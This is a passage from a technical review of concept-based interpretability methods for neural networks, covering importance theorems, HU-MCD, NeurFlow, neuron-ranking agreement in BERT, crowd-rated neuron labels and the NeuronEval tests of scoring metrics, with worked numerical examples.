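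### What the theorems about importance prove

For the second step, Fel and colleagues adapt methods that originally measured the importance of pixels, and evaluate the adapted methods with three tests. *Concept deletion* sets the concepts' amounts in U to zero one by one, starting with the most important, and records how quickly the class score falls. *Concept insertion* starts with all amounts at zero and adds concepts back. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly under deletion and rise quickly under insertion, so one can summarise each curve by the area under it. *C-μFidelity* removes random sets of concepts and measures how strongly the drop in the score correlates with the total importance of the removed concepts.

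In the last hidden layer, the class score has the same form as in the bird models:

score = b + Σ u_i w_i

Here u_i is the amount of concept i in the image, w_i is its weight for the class and b is a constant. Most of the importance methods then reduce to simple expressions:

| Method | How it measures importance | Result in the last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the score | w_i |
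| SmoothGrad | average slope after adding noise | w_i |
| Gradient × input | slope times amount | u_i w_i |
| Occlusion | drop in score when the amount becomes zero | u_i w_i |
| Integrated gradients | average slope between zero and the actual amount, times the amount | proportional to u_i w_i |
| RISE | average score with this concept kept and others randomly reduced | half of u_i w_i, plus a constant |
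| VarGrad | variation of the slope after adding noise | 0 |

The four methods based on u_i w_i, the "weight × activation" ranking from the bird models, always put the concepts in the same order. Fel and colleagues prove that this order gives the best possible result on deletion and insertion. This is because removing a concept lowers the score by exactly u_i w_i, so removing the largest contribution first leaves the lowest possible score after every step. On C-μFidelity, the four methods reach a correlation of 1 because the drop in the score is the sum of the removed contributions.

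Ranking by gradient alone has no such guarantee. Suppose "mane" has a weight of 3 and an amount of 0.2, "stripes" has a weight of 1 and an amount of 2, and b is zero. The score is 2.6. Ranking by gradient puts "mane" first, and deleting the concepts in that order gives scores of 2.6, 2.0 and 0. Ranking by contribution puts "stripes" first and gives 2.6, 0.6 and 0, so the score falls faster. VarGrad can't rank the two concepts.

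CRAFT's importance score, the Sobol index, isn't among the four either. It measures how much the class score varies when a concept is randomly reduced. In the last layer this depends on the square of u_i w_i, so a concept that lowers the class score by 2 ranks above one that raises it by 1, even though deleting the first concept would raise the score.

The theorems are correct but narrow. They define removal as setting u_i to zero, which is exactly what occlusion measures, so no other method can score higher. A labelling method has the same advantage when it is graded by the rule that chose its labels. The proof also takes only the class score as its target, although the prediction depends on the scores of other classes too. And it treats the reconstruction U Vᵀ as the real activations, while the table above shows substantial errors for all three extraction methods. The theorems are most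 useful for showing that researchers don't need to compare the four methods in this layer, because they give the same ranking.

These scores all apply to single images and can be turned into a ranking for a class in more than one way. Fel and colleagues count how often a concept is the most important one (its *prevalence*) and compute the network's accuracy on those images (the concept's *reliability*). For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the top concept in 90% of images. When a pile of round yellow objects was the top concept, the network was right only 40% of the time.

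### HU-MCD: segments without a grey background

ACE fills the area around each segment with grey, but the network may respond to the grey or to the outline of the segment. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), try to avoid this with a method called HU-MCD:

1. Take 400 photographs of a class and outline the objects and parts in them with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which learned from outlines drawn by people.
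2. Pass each segment through the network together with its mask, so that layers after the first can ignore values that come only from hidden pixels.
3. Cluster the segments' activations. The number of clusters is the average number of segments per photograph.
4. Represent each cluster by several directions instead of one, using PCA on its members.
5. Split the class score into the contribution of each cluster and a remainder that belongs to none of them.

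The concepts' contributions and the remainder add up exactly to the class score, so the remainder is the part of the score that the concepts fail to explain. Grobrügge and colleagues also call this property completeness, but they compute it from the network's weights, while Yeh and colleagues measure recovered accuracy. A completeness of 0.7 in one paper is therefore not comparable with 0.7 in the other.

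HU-MCD extends an earlier method, MCD, which uses the squares of the activation grid instead of outlined segments. To compare both with ACE, Grobrügge and colleagues used 50 validation photographs from each of ten ImageNet classes. They covered (deletion) or revealed (insertion) the concepts in order of importance and plotted the ResNet-50's accuracy against the share of covered pixels. HU-MCD had the best deletion curve. On insertion it did about as well as MCD or better, and Grobrügge and colleagues describe ACE's performance as near-random.

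This last result is hard to reconcile with Ghorbani and colleagues' test, in which ACE's top five concepts restored most of the accuracy. The two tests used different networks and images. ACE was also at a disadvantage in the later test because it used one TCAV ranking for all images of a class, while HU-MCD ranked concepts separately for each image. Scoring the importance of ACE's clusters for each image would show how much of the gap comes from the clusters themselves.

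### Why deletion curves differ

The meaning of a deletion curve depends on how concepts are removed. Ghorbani et al. and Grobrügge et al. hide parts of the image. This tests the real network on the whole image, but the result depends on what fills the gap. Grobrügge et al. note that many fill colours aren't neutral, and that programs which paint in a plausible background may restore the hidden information.

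Fel and colleagues instead set the amount of a concept to zero inside the network. This needs no fill colour, but zero doesn't always mean the concept is absent. Zero is the least an image can have under NMF, where amounts are never negative. PCA allows negative amounts, so changing an amount of −3 to zero adds more of the concept.

The comparison also depends on whether the horizontal axis shows the number of deleted concepts or the share of hidden pixels. Suppose method X finds one concept, "zebra", which covers 40% of the picture, and method Y divides the same area into four concepts of 10% each. Hiding the whole area lowers accuracy from 90% to 10%, and each quarter accounts for 20 points of the drop. After one deletion, accuracy is 10% for X and 70% for Y, so X looks much better if the axis shows concepts. If it shows pixels, the two curves fall along the same line. Grobrügge and colleagues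 use pixels, which is fairer to methods that produce small concepts.

### Faithful clusters that people can't read

A cluster can have a large effect on the output and still mean nothing to a person. Yeh and colleagues point out that if a set of concepts has high completeness but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on something hard to explain. Deletion curves can't detect whether a concept makes sense to people, so most of the papers add a human study.

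Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 participants sets of six image segments, five from the same concept and one intruder. Participants found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for hand-labelled concepts. When they described a concept in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym.

Grobrügge and colleagues set a harder task. Each of their 41 participants saw a photograph with one highlighted region and had to match it to one of five concepts from the same class. They also said which concepts they could recognise and described those in one or two words:

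| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Recognisable concepts | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable concepts with a description of their own | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |

ACE scored 99% in one study and 43% in the other. An intruder is easy to spot if the other five segments look alike, but matching also requires the concepts of a class to differ from each other. This was the biggest problem for MCD. Participants recognised half of its concepts, but often gave several of them the same description. This may be partly because Grobrügge and colleagues set MCD to produce at least five concepts per class, which could have split some into near-duplicates.

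Methods can also rank differently on faithfulness and readability. On insertion, MCD came close to HU-MCD, while ACE was near-random. But people matched ACE's concepts significantly better than MCD's. HU-MCD did best on both, which Grobrügge and colleagues attribute partly to SAM's outlines.

### No shared names and no shared number

Two labelling methods agree if they both return "dog" for a neuron, but comparing two clustering methods requires first deciding which of their clusters correspond. The papers mostly avoid this problem. Grobrügge and colleagues compare the words participants use, but only to see whether people agree about each method's own concepts. Fel and colleagues come closest to solving the problem when they measure stability. They extract concepts from different samples of images, pair them to maximize total similarity, and measure how similar the pairs are. The same procedure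 could compare two methods on the same layer, as long as they find the same number of concepts.

The number of clusters in ACE is a setting, so it usually differs between papers. Ghorbani and colleagues used 25 clusters per class, while *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, uses 10 by default and a different layer. Yeh and colleagues ran ACE with 15 clusters on images of artificial shapes and 150 on photographs of animals.

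The number of clusters can change which concept ranks first. If "ocean" adds 0.5 to completeness and "ship" adds 0.3, whatever else is in the set, ConceptSHAP ranks "ocean" first. But if a finer clustering splits "ocean" into three clusters that carry the same information, each gets a third of the 0.5, or about 0.17, and "ship" ranks first. TCAV doesn't divide credit among duplicates, so they can fill the top of its ranking.

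Ghorbani and colleagues found that ACE identified wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, all with similarly high TCAV scores. They left open whether the network treats these surfaces as different things or whether ACE should merge them. Yeh and colleagues removed one of any two concepts whose directions were nearly the same, which reduced 70 concepts for animals to 53. This helps, but the result depends on how similar two concepts must be before one is removed.

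### NeurFlow: clusters of neurons

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) clusters neurons instead of image segments. NeuroCartography, an earlier visualisation tool, also grouped neurons that detect similar features. NeurFlow adds a measure of how strongly one group influences another in the next layer.

It starts from the output neuron of a class and works backwards. For each neuron a, it collects V_a, the 50 image patches that activate the neuron most, and looks for the *core neurons* in the layer before. These are the neurons whose removal changes this collection most. If V_a′ is the new top 50 after switching off a set S of earlier neurons, the best set has the lowest overlap:

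overlap = |V_a ∩ V_a′| / |V_a|

NeurFlow uses integrated gradients to estimate how much each earlier neuron contributes to a's activation on the patches in V_a, then takes the 16 neurons whose contributions are largest in absolute value. It can't try every set of 16, because 512 neurons give about 10³⁰ of them.

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, so NeurFlow next clusters each neuron's patches by similarity. It chooses the number of clusters with a standard measure of how well separated they are. It puts two neurons in the same group if they share a kind of patch, and a language model that can process images then names the group.

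For each cluster of a's patches, the weight of the link from neuron i to a is its contribution T_i divided by the total size of all the core neurons' contributions:

w_i = T_i / Σ |T_j|, summed over the core neurons j

With contributions of 6, 3 and −1, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. The link between two groups is the sum of the weights between their neurons. This favours large groups. Five neurons with weights of 0.1 each sum to 0.5 and outrank a single neuron with a weight of 0.3, although an average would reverse the order. The sum makes sense for judging what would happen without the whole group.

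Cao and colleagues compared NeurFlow's choice of core neurons with a simpler rule that picks the neurons with the strongest connections to the target neuron. They switched off 16 neurons chosen by each method and measured the overlap for 100 target neurons. With NeurFlow's choice, the overlap was lower by 0.082 in a ResNet-50 and by 0.013 in GoogLeNet. Since each collection has 50 patches, switching off NeurFlow's neurons displaced about four more patches in the first network and less than one more in the second.

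A difference in this direction is plausible, because a strong connection has no effect when the earlier neuron is inactive. But the test favours NeurFlow somewhat, because NeurFlow calculates the contributions on the same patches that later determine the overlap, while the connection weights don't depend on any images. Using patches from other photographs would be fairer, which matters especially for GoogLeNet, where the gap is small.

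The core neurons also matter for the final prediction. When Cao and colleagues switched them off in one late layer of GoogLeNet, accuracy fell almost to zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. The core neurons overlapped considerably with those chosen by NeuronMCT, a method that selects neurons directly by their importance to the output. The F1 score, which is 1 for identical sets, was 0.72 in the ResNet-50 and 0.79 in GoogLeNet. The overlap with NeuCEPT, another such method, was lower, at 0.49 and 0.56.

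Switching off a group can also test whether its name fits. In a ResNet-50, NeurFlow found groups for pink petals and for green backgrounds that contributed to the class "bee". Many pictures the network had wrongly classified as bees activated these groups strongly, and switching the groups off changed the prediction. Cao and colleagues then looked for the images whose "bee" score fell most when they switched off each group, and these images showed petals or green backgrounds. This checks both a group's meaning and its effect on the output, but they report it only for selected examples.

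## Agreement between methods and between people when no correct label is known

Cao and colleagues compared NeurFlow's core neurons with those chosen by two other methods because nobody has a list of the correct neurons. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark on this kind of agreement between methods in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*. Other researchers rely on human raters, or test whether an explanation helps someone predict what a network will do.

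### Six ways to rank the same neurons

Fan and colleagues studied BERT and two other language models, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons. They started with a concept, such as nouns, and ranked the neurons for it, which reverses the usual search. They measured activations on words in sentences rather than on images.

They compared six methods, two of which score each neuron separately. *Probeless*, from Antverg and Belinkov, uses MAD, the difference in average activation, without dividing it by the spread. The other uses IoU, as Mu and Andreas did for images.

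The other four methods train a classifier, or *probe*, to recognise the concept from the activations, then rank the neurons by their role in the probe. Lasso, Ridge and LCA use a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. Lasso's penalty sets most weights to zero and leaves a few neurons, while Ridge's tends to spread the weight over neurons that carry the same information. LCA combines both penalties. The Gaussian method fits a bell-shaped distribution to the activations and adds neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the probe.

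Researchers usually test such a ranking by training a new classifier on the selected neurons alone. These are the average accuracies for parts of speech in BERT:

| Neurons selected by | 30 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 95% | 98% |
| Lasso | 93% | 96% |
| Probeless | 92% | 96% |
| IoU | 91% | 95% |
| Random choice | 81% | 92% |

Antverg and Belinkov had already warned that this test favours methods that themselves use a classifier. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both respond strongly to names of people, and neuron 3 responds more weakly to names of places. A method that scores neurons separately ranks neurons 1 and 2 highest for proper nouns. But a classifier identifies proper nouns better using neurons 1 and 3, because neuron 2 adds no information beyond what neuron 1 provides. The test therefore penalises a ranking that correctly identifies the two neurons with the strongest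 response.

Another problem is that a classifier using 100 random neurons is right 92% of the time, so much of its success comes from its training and not from the choice of neurons.

### Scoring a method by its agreement with the others

Fan and colleagues instead assume that a neuron is more likely to matter for a concept if several methods select it. They use two scores, both based on each method's top s neurons:

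- *AvgOverlap* is the average IoU between a method's list and each of the other lists, where IoU now counts neurons instead of images.
- *NeuronVote* takes order into account. Each of the other methods gives s points to its first neuron, s − 1 to its second, and so on. The s neurons with the most points form a consensus list, and the score is the IoU between that list and the method's own.

Here is an example with three methods and s = 3:

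| Method | Its top neurons, in order | Consensus of the other two | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 4, 2 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| B | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 4, 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 4, 1, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

A and B share two of four neurons, an IoU of 0.5. A and C share one of five, an IoU of 0.2, so A's AvgOverlap is the mean, 0.35. The consensus for A adds up the points from B and C, so neuron 1 gets 3 + 2, neuron 4 gets 1 + 3, neuron 2 gets 2 and neuron 5 gets 1. B has the highest AvgOverlap but only ties with A on NeuronVote. C ties with A on AvgOverlap but comes last on NeuronVote because its first choice, neuron 4, just misses the consensus of A and B.

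Fan and colleagues used the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons. These are the averages for parts of speech in three layers of BERT:

| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| LCA | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random choice | 0.021 | 0.021 |

All six methods agree with each other more than expected by chance, since random lists of these lengths have an average IoU of about 0.02. But their ranking differs from the one in the classifier test, with Ridge falling from first to near the middle and Probeless moving to the top.

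Fan and colleagues conclude that the best methods share more than 60% of their top neurons. This is true of some pairs in some layers, such as Probeless and LCA (66% in BERT's first layer) and LCA and Lasso (up to 64%). Probeless and IoU never overlapped by more than 30%, although both work directly from activations. Using IoU instead of a difference in averages, as Probeless does, can therefore change most of the top-ranked neurons, just as it can change a neuron's label.

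They also describe Probeless as the most compatible method in every layer and model. It had the highest NeuronVote in eight of the nine cases, but LCA was slightly ahead in BERT's first layer, 0.501 to 0.497. Probeless was also steadier between BERT's middle and last layers, where its score fell from 0.550 to 0.515 while LCA's fell from 0.544 to 0.391.

### When methods agree for the wrong reason

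Methods that share a bias will also agree with each other. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare such methods to a lobby that skews a vote. A new method that finds different neurons would get a low score even if it were right. To address this, the researchers include many methods that work on different principles and publish the overlap of every pair, so that readers can spot groups that may share a bias. They consider the problem "more theoretical than practical" if the methods are varied enough.

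Their six methods are less varied than this answer requires. Lasso and LCA train the same kind of classifier, and LCA's penalty includes Lasso's. Their overlap of 0.64 adds 0.64/5, or 0.13, to the AvgOverlap of each, about half of each method's score. The agreement between Probeless and LCA is better evidence because Probeless trains no classifier.

Even that agreement could come from the data. If every proper noun in the sentences is capitalised, all six methods might select neurons that detect capitals, and a table of overlaps wouldn't show this. The table also can't show whether the Gaussian method scores low because it is wrong or because it found something the others missed. Antverg and Belinkov found that the Gaussian method tends to memorise its training task, which is a better reason to doubt it than its lack of agreement with the other methods.

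### Asking people about more than the top images

Human raters don't use the methods' formulas, but they usually see only the images that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen and Weng used this design to test CLIP-Dissect's labels for 500 random neurons. Such ratings measure only recall, so they favour labels that are too general.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, changed the task by asking raters to select the images that show the concept from 15 at a time. The score is the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations over their whole range. Evaluating a single label with three answers for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost $600, at $0.004 per answer.

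Paying for labels on a small random sample instead doesn't work well, because most concepts are rare. A sample of 180 images will usually include none of the 50 photographs of a given class. *Model-guided importance sampling* favors the images that probably affect the correlation most. If ā is an image's activation and c̄ the presence of the concept, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is the average of ā · c̄ over all images. SigLIP estimates c̄, and the program draws images with probability proportional to the size of the resulting product. One draw in five is completely random, in case SigLIP is wrong. Images that were more likely to be drawn count for less in the average.

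For example, suppose 10 out of 1,000 images show a submarine, and ā · c̄ is 20 for each of them and roughly 0 for the rest. The correlation is 10 × 20/1,000 = 0.2. A random sample of 20 images has an 82% chance of missing every submarine and giving an estimate of 0. If it contains one submarine, the estimate is 20/20 = 1. If half of the draws are submarines instead, each submarine is 50 times as likely to come up as in a random sample, so its value is divided by 50, which gives 20/50 = 0.4. With ten submarines in a sample of 20, the estimate is 10 × 0.4/20 = 0.2, the correct value.

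On average, this method needed about 13 times fewer images to reach the same accuracy. The gain depends on how well SigLIP detects the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports the average error with 180 images for neurons whose correct concept was known. Where SigLIP detected the concept almost perfectly, as it did for about half of the neurons, the error fell from 68% with random sampling to 9% with this method. Where SigLIP was close to guessing, the error only fell from 27.1% to 26.8%.

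### Correcting for raters' mistakes

The crowd workers were wrong about 23% of the time, which is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 50 of 50,000 images show a concept, a rater with this error rate would correctly mark about 38 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others.

The researchers combine several answers with Bayes' rule, which also takes into account how likely the concept was before anyone answered. Suppose that this probability is 5% and that two of three raters say yes. The probability that the image shows the concept is then

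0.77² · 0.23 · 0.05 / (0.77² · 0.23 · 0.05 + 0.23² · 0.77 · 0.95) = 0.15

A majority vote would have counted the concept as present. Even three yeses give a probability of only 66%. In another version of the method, SigLIP supplies the starting probability for each image. If that probability were 60%, two yeses out of three would raise it to 83%.

Sampling and Bayes' rule together reduced the cost about 40-fold. The study covered 1,000 labels for $2,160, with 180 images per label and three raters per image. Individual scores are still rough, though averages over many neurons are more reliable. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), the first version of the study, used 90 images per label and two raters per image, with an expected error of 12% to 16%. The final version collected three times as many answers per label, but its expected error was higher, at 20% to 25%.

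### How the methods rank with the new design

The final study used 100 neurons from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, and compared five methods. Four have come up already: Linear Explanations (limited to one concept here), CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect (DnD). The fifth, MAIA, has a language model that can process images write and run code to investigate each neuron. The table shows the average correlations:

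| Network | Starting probability | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | DnD | MAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% for every image | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.088 |
| ResNet-50 | from SigLIP | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.118 | 0.099 |
| Vision transformer | 5% for every image | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.056 |
| Vision transformer | from SigLIP | 0.245 | 0.157 | 0.117 | 0.090 | 0.126 |

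Linear Explanations came first in every row. The researchers give the same explanation as Bouanani and colleagues, that the method fits the whole range of activations.

However, this version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its labels, so starting probabilities from SigLIP may favour it. On the vision transformer, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is 0.088 with SigLIP's probabilities and 0.008 without them. Without them, the lead isn't statistically significant on either network (p = 0.06 and p = 0.43), but its leads over the other three methods remain significant. A test that compared the labels neuron by neuron might show whether Linear Explanations or CLIP-Dissect is better.

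The order of the methods is consistent mainly for first place, although the researchers describe it as quite consistent. INVERT ranks second on the ResNet-50 with SigLIP's probabilities and fourth without them. On the vision transformer, MAIA ranks third with the probabilities and last without them.

When Bai and colleagues showed crowd workers only the top images, the workers rated DnD's labels clearly higher than CLIP-Dissect's. Under the new design, which covers the full range of activations, DnD does about as well as CLIP-Dissect or worse. The researchers suggest that methods based on language models produce labels that describe the top images in too much detail and vary more in quality. MAIA, for instance, sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity".

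### How much raters agree

The study used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement between raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters each say yes to 10% of images at random, they will agree on 82% of the images (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 87% would then give a kappa of (0.87 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.28. The crowd workers' kappa was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 and 0.19 for the vision transformer. In a smaller test on ten output neurons, it was 0.40 for crowd workers and 0.77 for three of the researchers. More careful raters would therefore help, though some of the disagreement comes from vague labels.

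The smaller test used ImageNet classes as concepts, so it also had known answers and could measure how accurate the scores were, which agreement alone can't show. Without any human input, SigLIP's estimates were about as accurate as 800 human answers per label. The main study collected 540, so SigLIP alone would probably have been slightly more accurate than the human answers alone. But ImageNet classes are easy for SigLIP, and human answers may be more useful for a hidden neuron that responds to something harder to name. SigLIP's estimates need to be checked against human answers, as do the ratings of bird explanations by the panel of models.

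A further test grades the labels without raters or SigLIP. For each class in a new dataset, the program finds the ResNet-50 neuron whose label is most similar to the class name and measures how well the neuron's activation separates that class from the others. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the average AUC was 0.787 for Linear Explanations, 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.751 for INVERT and 0.697 for DnD. Linear Explanations also came first on CIFAR-100 and Places365, although it led CLIP-Dissect by only 0.001 on Places365. These results support its lead in the crowd study.

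### Predicting what a classifier will do

Labels can also be tested by their usefulness to someone who has to predict a network's behaviour. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, do this for text classifiers, with a language model in the role of the user. For a classifier that assigns short biographies to professions, the test has three phases:

1. The user reads a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter most for each profession. For "surgeon", these might be healthcare, hospital and surgery.
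2. The user sees example biographies with the classifier's answers and the concepts that contributed to each one.
3. The user predicts the classifier's answers for new biographies, without any explanations.

The score is the share of correct predictions in the third phase. This phase omits explanations because one such as "surgery: very important" would give away the answer "surgeon".

A user's prediction counts as correct if it matches the classifier's answer, even when the classifier is wrong. A user who ignores the explanations but does the task well can therefore get a high score. If the classifier is right about 90 of 100 biographies, a user who always names the true profession scores 90%, and the explanations can help only with the other ten. Poché and colleagues include prompts without explanations as a baseline, and the gain over this baseline is more informative than the score.

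Scores from different datasets or classifiers aren't comparable, so Poché and colleagues count wins. In each setting, a method gets 2 points against a rival if its score is higher, 1 if they tie and 0 if it is lower. A method beats or ties with a rival overall if it gets at least half of the available points, and methods are ranked by how many rivals they beat or tie with. This rule would have ranked INVERT, CLIP-Dissect and DnD equally, because each beat one rival and lost to another. It also ignores the size of each win, although they test the average differences separately.

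NMF, the extraction method that Fel and colleagues recommended as a compromise, ranked first overall. In one of their examples, another technique, SVD, scored better on several standard metrics, but its concepts were less useful for predicting the classifier.

Unlike agreement between methods, this test has a correct answer, because the classifier's output is known. Concepts that every method finds but that don't help predict the output would score no higher than the baseline. The test covers extraction, naming and importance together, so finding out which is at fault requires varying one step at a time. A high score doesn't prove that the concepts describe the classifier's inner workings, since a list of typical words for each profession might help just as much. A language model may also use explanations differently from a person. Poché and colleagues say that the test can't replace human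 studies, but it let them run 24,560 experiments for about $7.

### Testing the measures themselves

All these comparisons assume that the measure works. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) borrows two requirements for measures from psychological testing. A measure is *reliable* if it gives consistent results, and *valid* if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

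They apply these requirements mainly to measures for language models. Their faithfulness measures record how much removing a concept from the activations, or slightly increasing it, changes the output. Their readability measures record the similarity in meaning among the words that most activate a concept.

They check reliability in three ways:

- *Test-retest reliability* is the correlation between two runs of a measure on the same concepts. The usual minimum is 0.9.
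- *Subset consistency* shows whether different parts of the data give similar results.
- *Inter-rater reliability* is the agreement between raters about the order of the concepts.

For subset consistency, they use Cronbach's alpha. With J subsets,

α = J/(J − 1) · (variance of the total scores − sum of the variances within subsets) / (variance of the total scores)

Suppose three concepts score 1, 2 and 3 on one half of the data and 1, 3 and 2 on the other. The scores on each half have a variance of 2/3. The concepts' total scores are 2, 5 and 5, with a variance of 2, so α = 2 · (2 − 4/3)/2 = 0.67. If the scores were the same on both halves, α would be 1.

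Li and colleagues rejected four measures as unreliable, including one in which a language model describes a concept from a few examples and then predicts the concept's activations from that description. ConSim also depends on a language model's predictions, so its use of seven random seeds is sensible.

Test-retest reliability is measured by correlation, so it doesn't detect when every score shifts by the same amount. A benchmark would still pass if all its scores fell by 0.08 in a second run. Its scores would be safe to compare within a run but not between papers, which is the problem with the published CoSy results.

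A reliable measure may still not be valid. For example, counting the letters in a label gives the same result every time, but that number has nothing to do with the neuron. To check validity, Li and colleagues compare automatic measures of readability with human ratings, and find a high correlation for their own. They also examine how the measures correlate with each other, since two measures of readability should correlate more strongly with each other than with a measure of faithfulness.

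Noise in the human ratings limits how strongly they can be expected to correlate with an automatic measure. If the automatic measure has a reliability of 0.9 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation is at most √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.67, even if both measure the same thing. When raters agree as little as the crowd workers did, a low correlation may be due to the ratings rather than the automatic measure.

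## NeuronEval: tests of the scoring rules themselves

If someone makes a correct label worse, a sound scoring rule should give it a lower score. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues reviewed 19 studies and tested 18 scoring rules for this property. Only five passed. Recall, activation AUC and MAD, which many of the comparisons so far depend on, were among those that failed.

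### One format for 19 studies

The *NeuronEval* framework describes an evaluation with two lists of numbers, each with one entry per image. The *activation vector* a contains the neuron's activation on each image, and the *concept vector* c contains the probability that each image shows the concept. A metric is a formula s(a, c).

The studies differ mainly in the formula they use and in where c comes from. When raters supply c, each entry is the share of raters who saw the concept in the corresponding image. A model such as SigLIP can also estimate these values. In CoSy, c is 1 for the generated pictures and 0 for the control photographs. Network Dissection also fits this format, with one entry per pixel.

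The output-neuron test from CLIP-Dissect doesn't fit the NeuronEval framework, because it compares the wording of a label with the class name and doesn't check which images show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues don't consider comparisons with a "correct" text very reliable, since many neurons have no single correct description.

### What each metric ignores

Several of the 18 metrics are new here. Two of them use the four cells from the first section:

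- Accuracy = (both + neither) / all images.
- F1 = 2 · both / (2 · both + neuron only + concept only). This is the harmonic mean of recall and precision.

*Correlation* uses the full range of activations. With ā and c̄ for the averages, σ for the spreads and n for the number of images,

correlation(a, c) = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(cᵢ − c̄) / (n σ_a σ_c), summed over the images i.

*Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to ranks instead of values.

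*AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, suits graded concept values. The program lowers a cut-off on c step by step, so that more and more images count as showing the concept. At each step i it computes recall Rᵢ and precision Pᵢ, and then

AUPRC = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) Pᵢ.

If c contains only zeros and ones, this simplifies to R · P + (1 − R) · γ, where γ is the share of images with high activation.

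*Balanced accuracy* averages the success rates on images with and without high activation. *Concept AUC* is the chance that a random image with high activation has a higher concept value than a random image without high activation. Balanced accuracy, concept AUC and AUPRC each have an inverse that swaps the roles of neuron and concept. The inverse of concept AUC is activation AUC.

The metrics fall into groups according to what they ignore:

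| Ignored | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Images without high activation | recall; WPMI, apart from its second term |
| Images without the concept | precision |
| Images with neither (entirely or nearly) | IoU, F1, cosine similarity, AUPRC, inverse AUPRC |
| Nothing, but images with neither dominate the score | accuracy, Spearman correlation |
| How many images have high activation and how many don't | balanced accuracy, concept AUC |
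| How many images show the concept and how many don't | inverse balanced accuracy, activation AUC, MAD |
| Most images outside the neuron's top ones | correlation and Spearman correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Only the scale and average of the activations | correlation |

### Two ways to spoil a correct label

The tests start from a neuron and its correct concept, and change only the concept vector.

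The *missing labels test* removes each positive label with probability one half. This imitates a concept that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats.

The *extra labels test* falsely adds a label to random images until about twice as many images have it. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

A metric succeeds on a neuron if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its pass rate is the share of neurons on which it succeeds. Oikarinen and colleagues count a metric as passing if its average pass rate is above 90% in both tests, for real neurons and for simulated ones that match their concept perfectly.

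### A concept in one image out of a thousand

Suppose a collection has 100,000 images, of which 100 show a lighthouse. A neuron has an activation of 1 on exactly those 100 images and 0 on the rest. With the correct labels, every metric in the next table has a score of 1. These are the scores after each change:

| Metric | 100 false labels added | 50 correct labels removed |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 |
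| Precision | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| Activation AUC | 0.75 | 0.9997 |
| MAD | 0.5 | 0.9995 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| AUPRC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

After the first change, half of the labels are wrong, but accuracy falls only to 0.999 because there are 100 errors among 100,000 images. After the second change, activation AUC compares the 50 labelled lighthouses with 99,950 unlabelled images, and the 50 lighthouses among the unlabelled images are too few to change the score much. IoU leaves out images that have neither the label nor a high activation. It divides by only 200 images after the first change and 100 after the second, so the same errors cut it in half.

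Recall and precision each fail one test however common the concept is. Accuracy and activation AUC fail only when the concept is rare. For a perfect neuron whose concept appears in a share γ of the images, the extra labels lower accuracy by γ, and the missing labels lower activation AUC by γ/(2(2 − γ)). If lighthouses were in 10% of the images, accuracy would fall by 0.1 and activation AUC by 0.026, both easy to notice. IoU falls to 0.5 for any γ.

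A score of 0.9997 is still less than 1, so activation AUC still ranks the correct label higher. For real neurons in the output layer of a vision transformer, its pass rate on missing labels rises from 21% with the usual threshold of 0.001 to 78% with a threshold of 0.0001. The score therefore usually moves in the right direction, but only slightly. Published comparisons of methods depend on gaps of about 0.01, so they could easily miss a label that covers only half of what a neuron detects. The lower threshold barely helps MAD, whose pass rate rises only from 51% to 53%.

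### Pass rates on real neurons

The real neurons come from eight settings, which cover image classifiers and language models, output neurons and hidden ones. These are the average pass rates:

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | passes |
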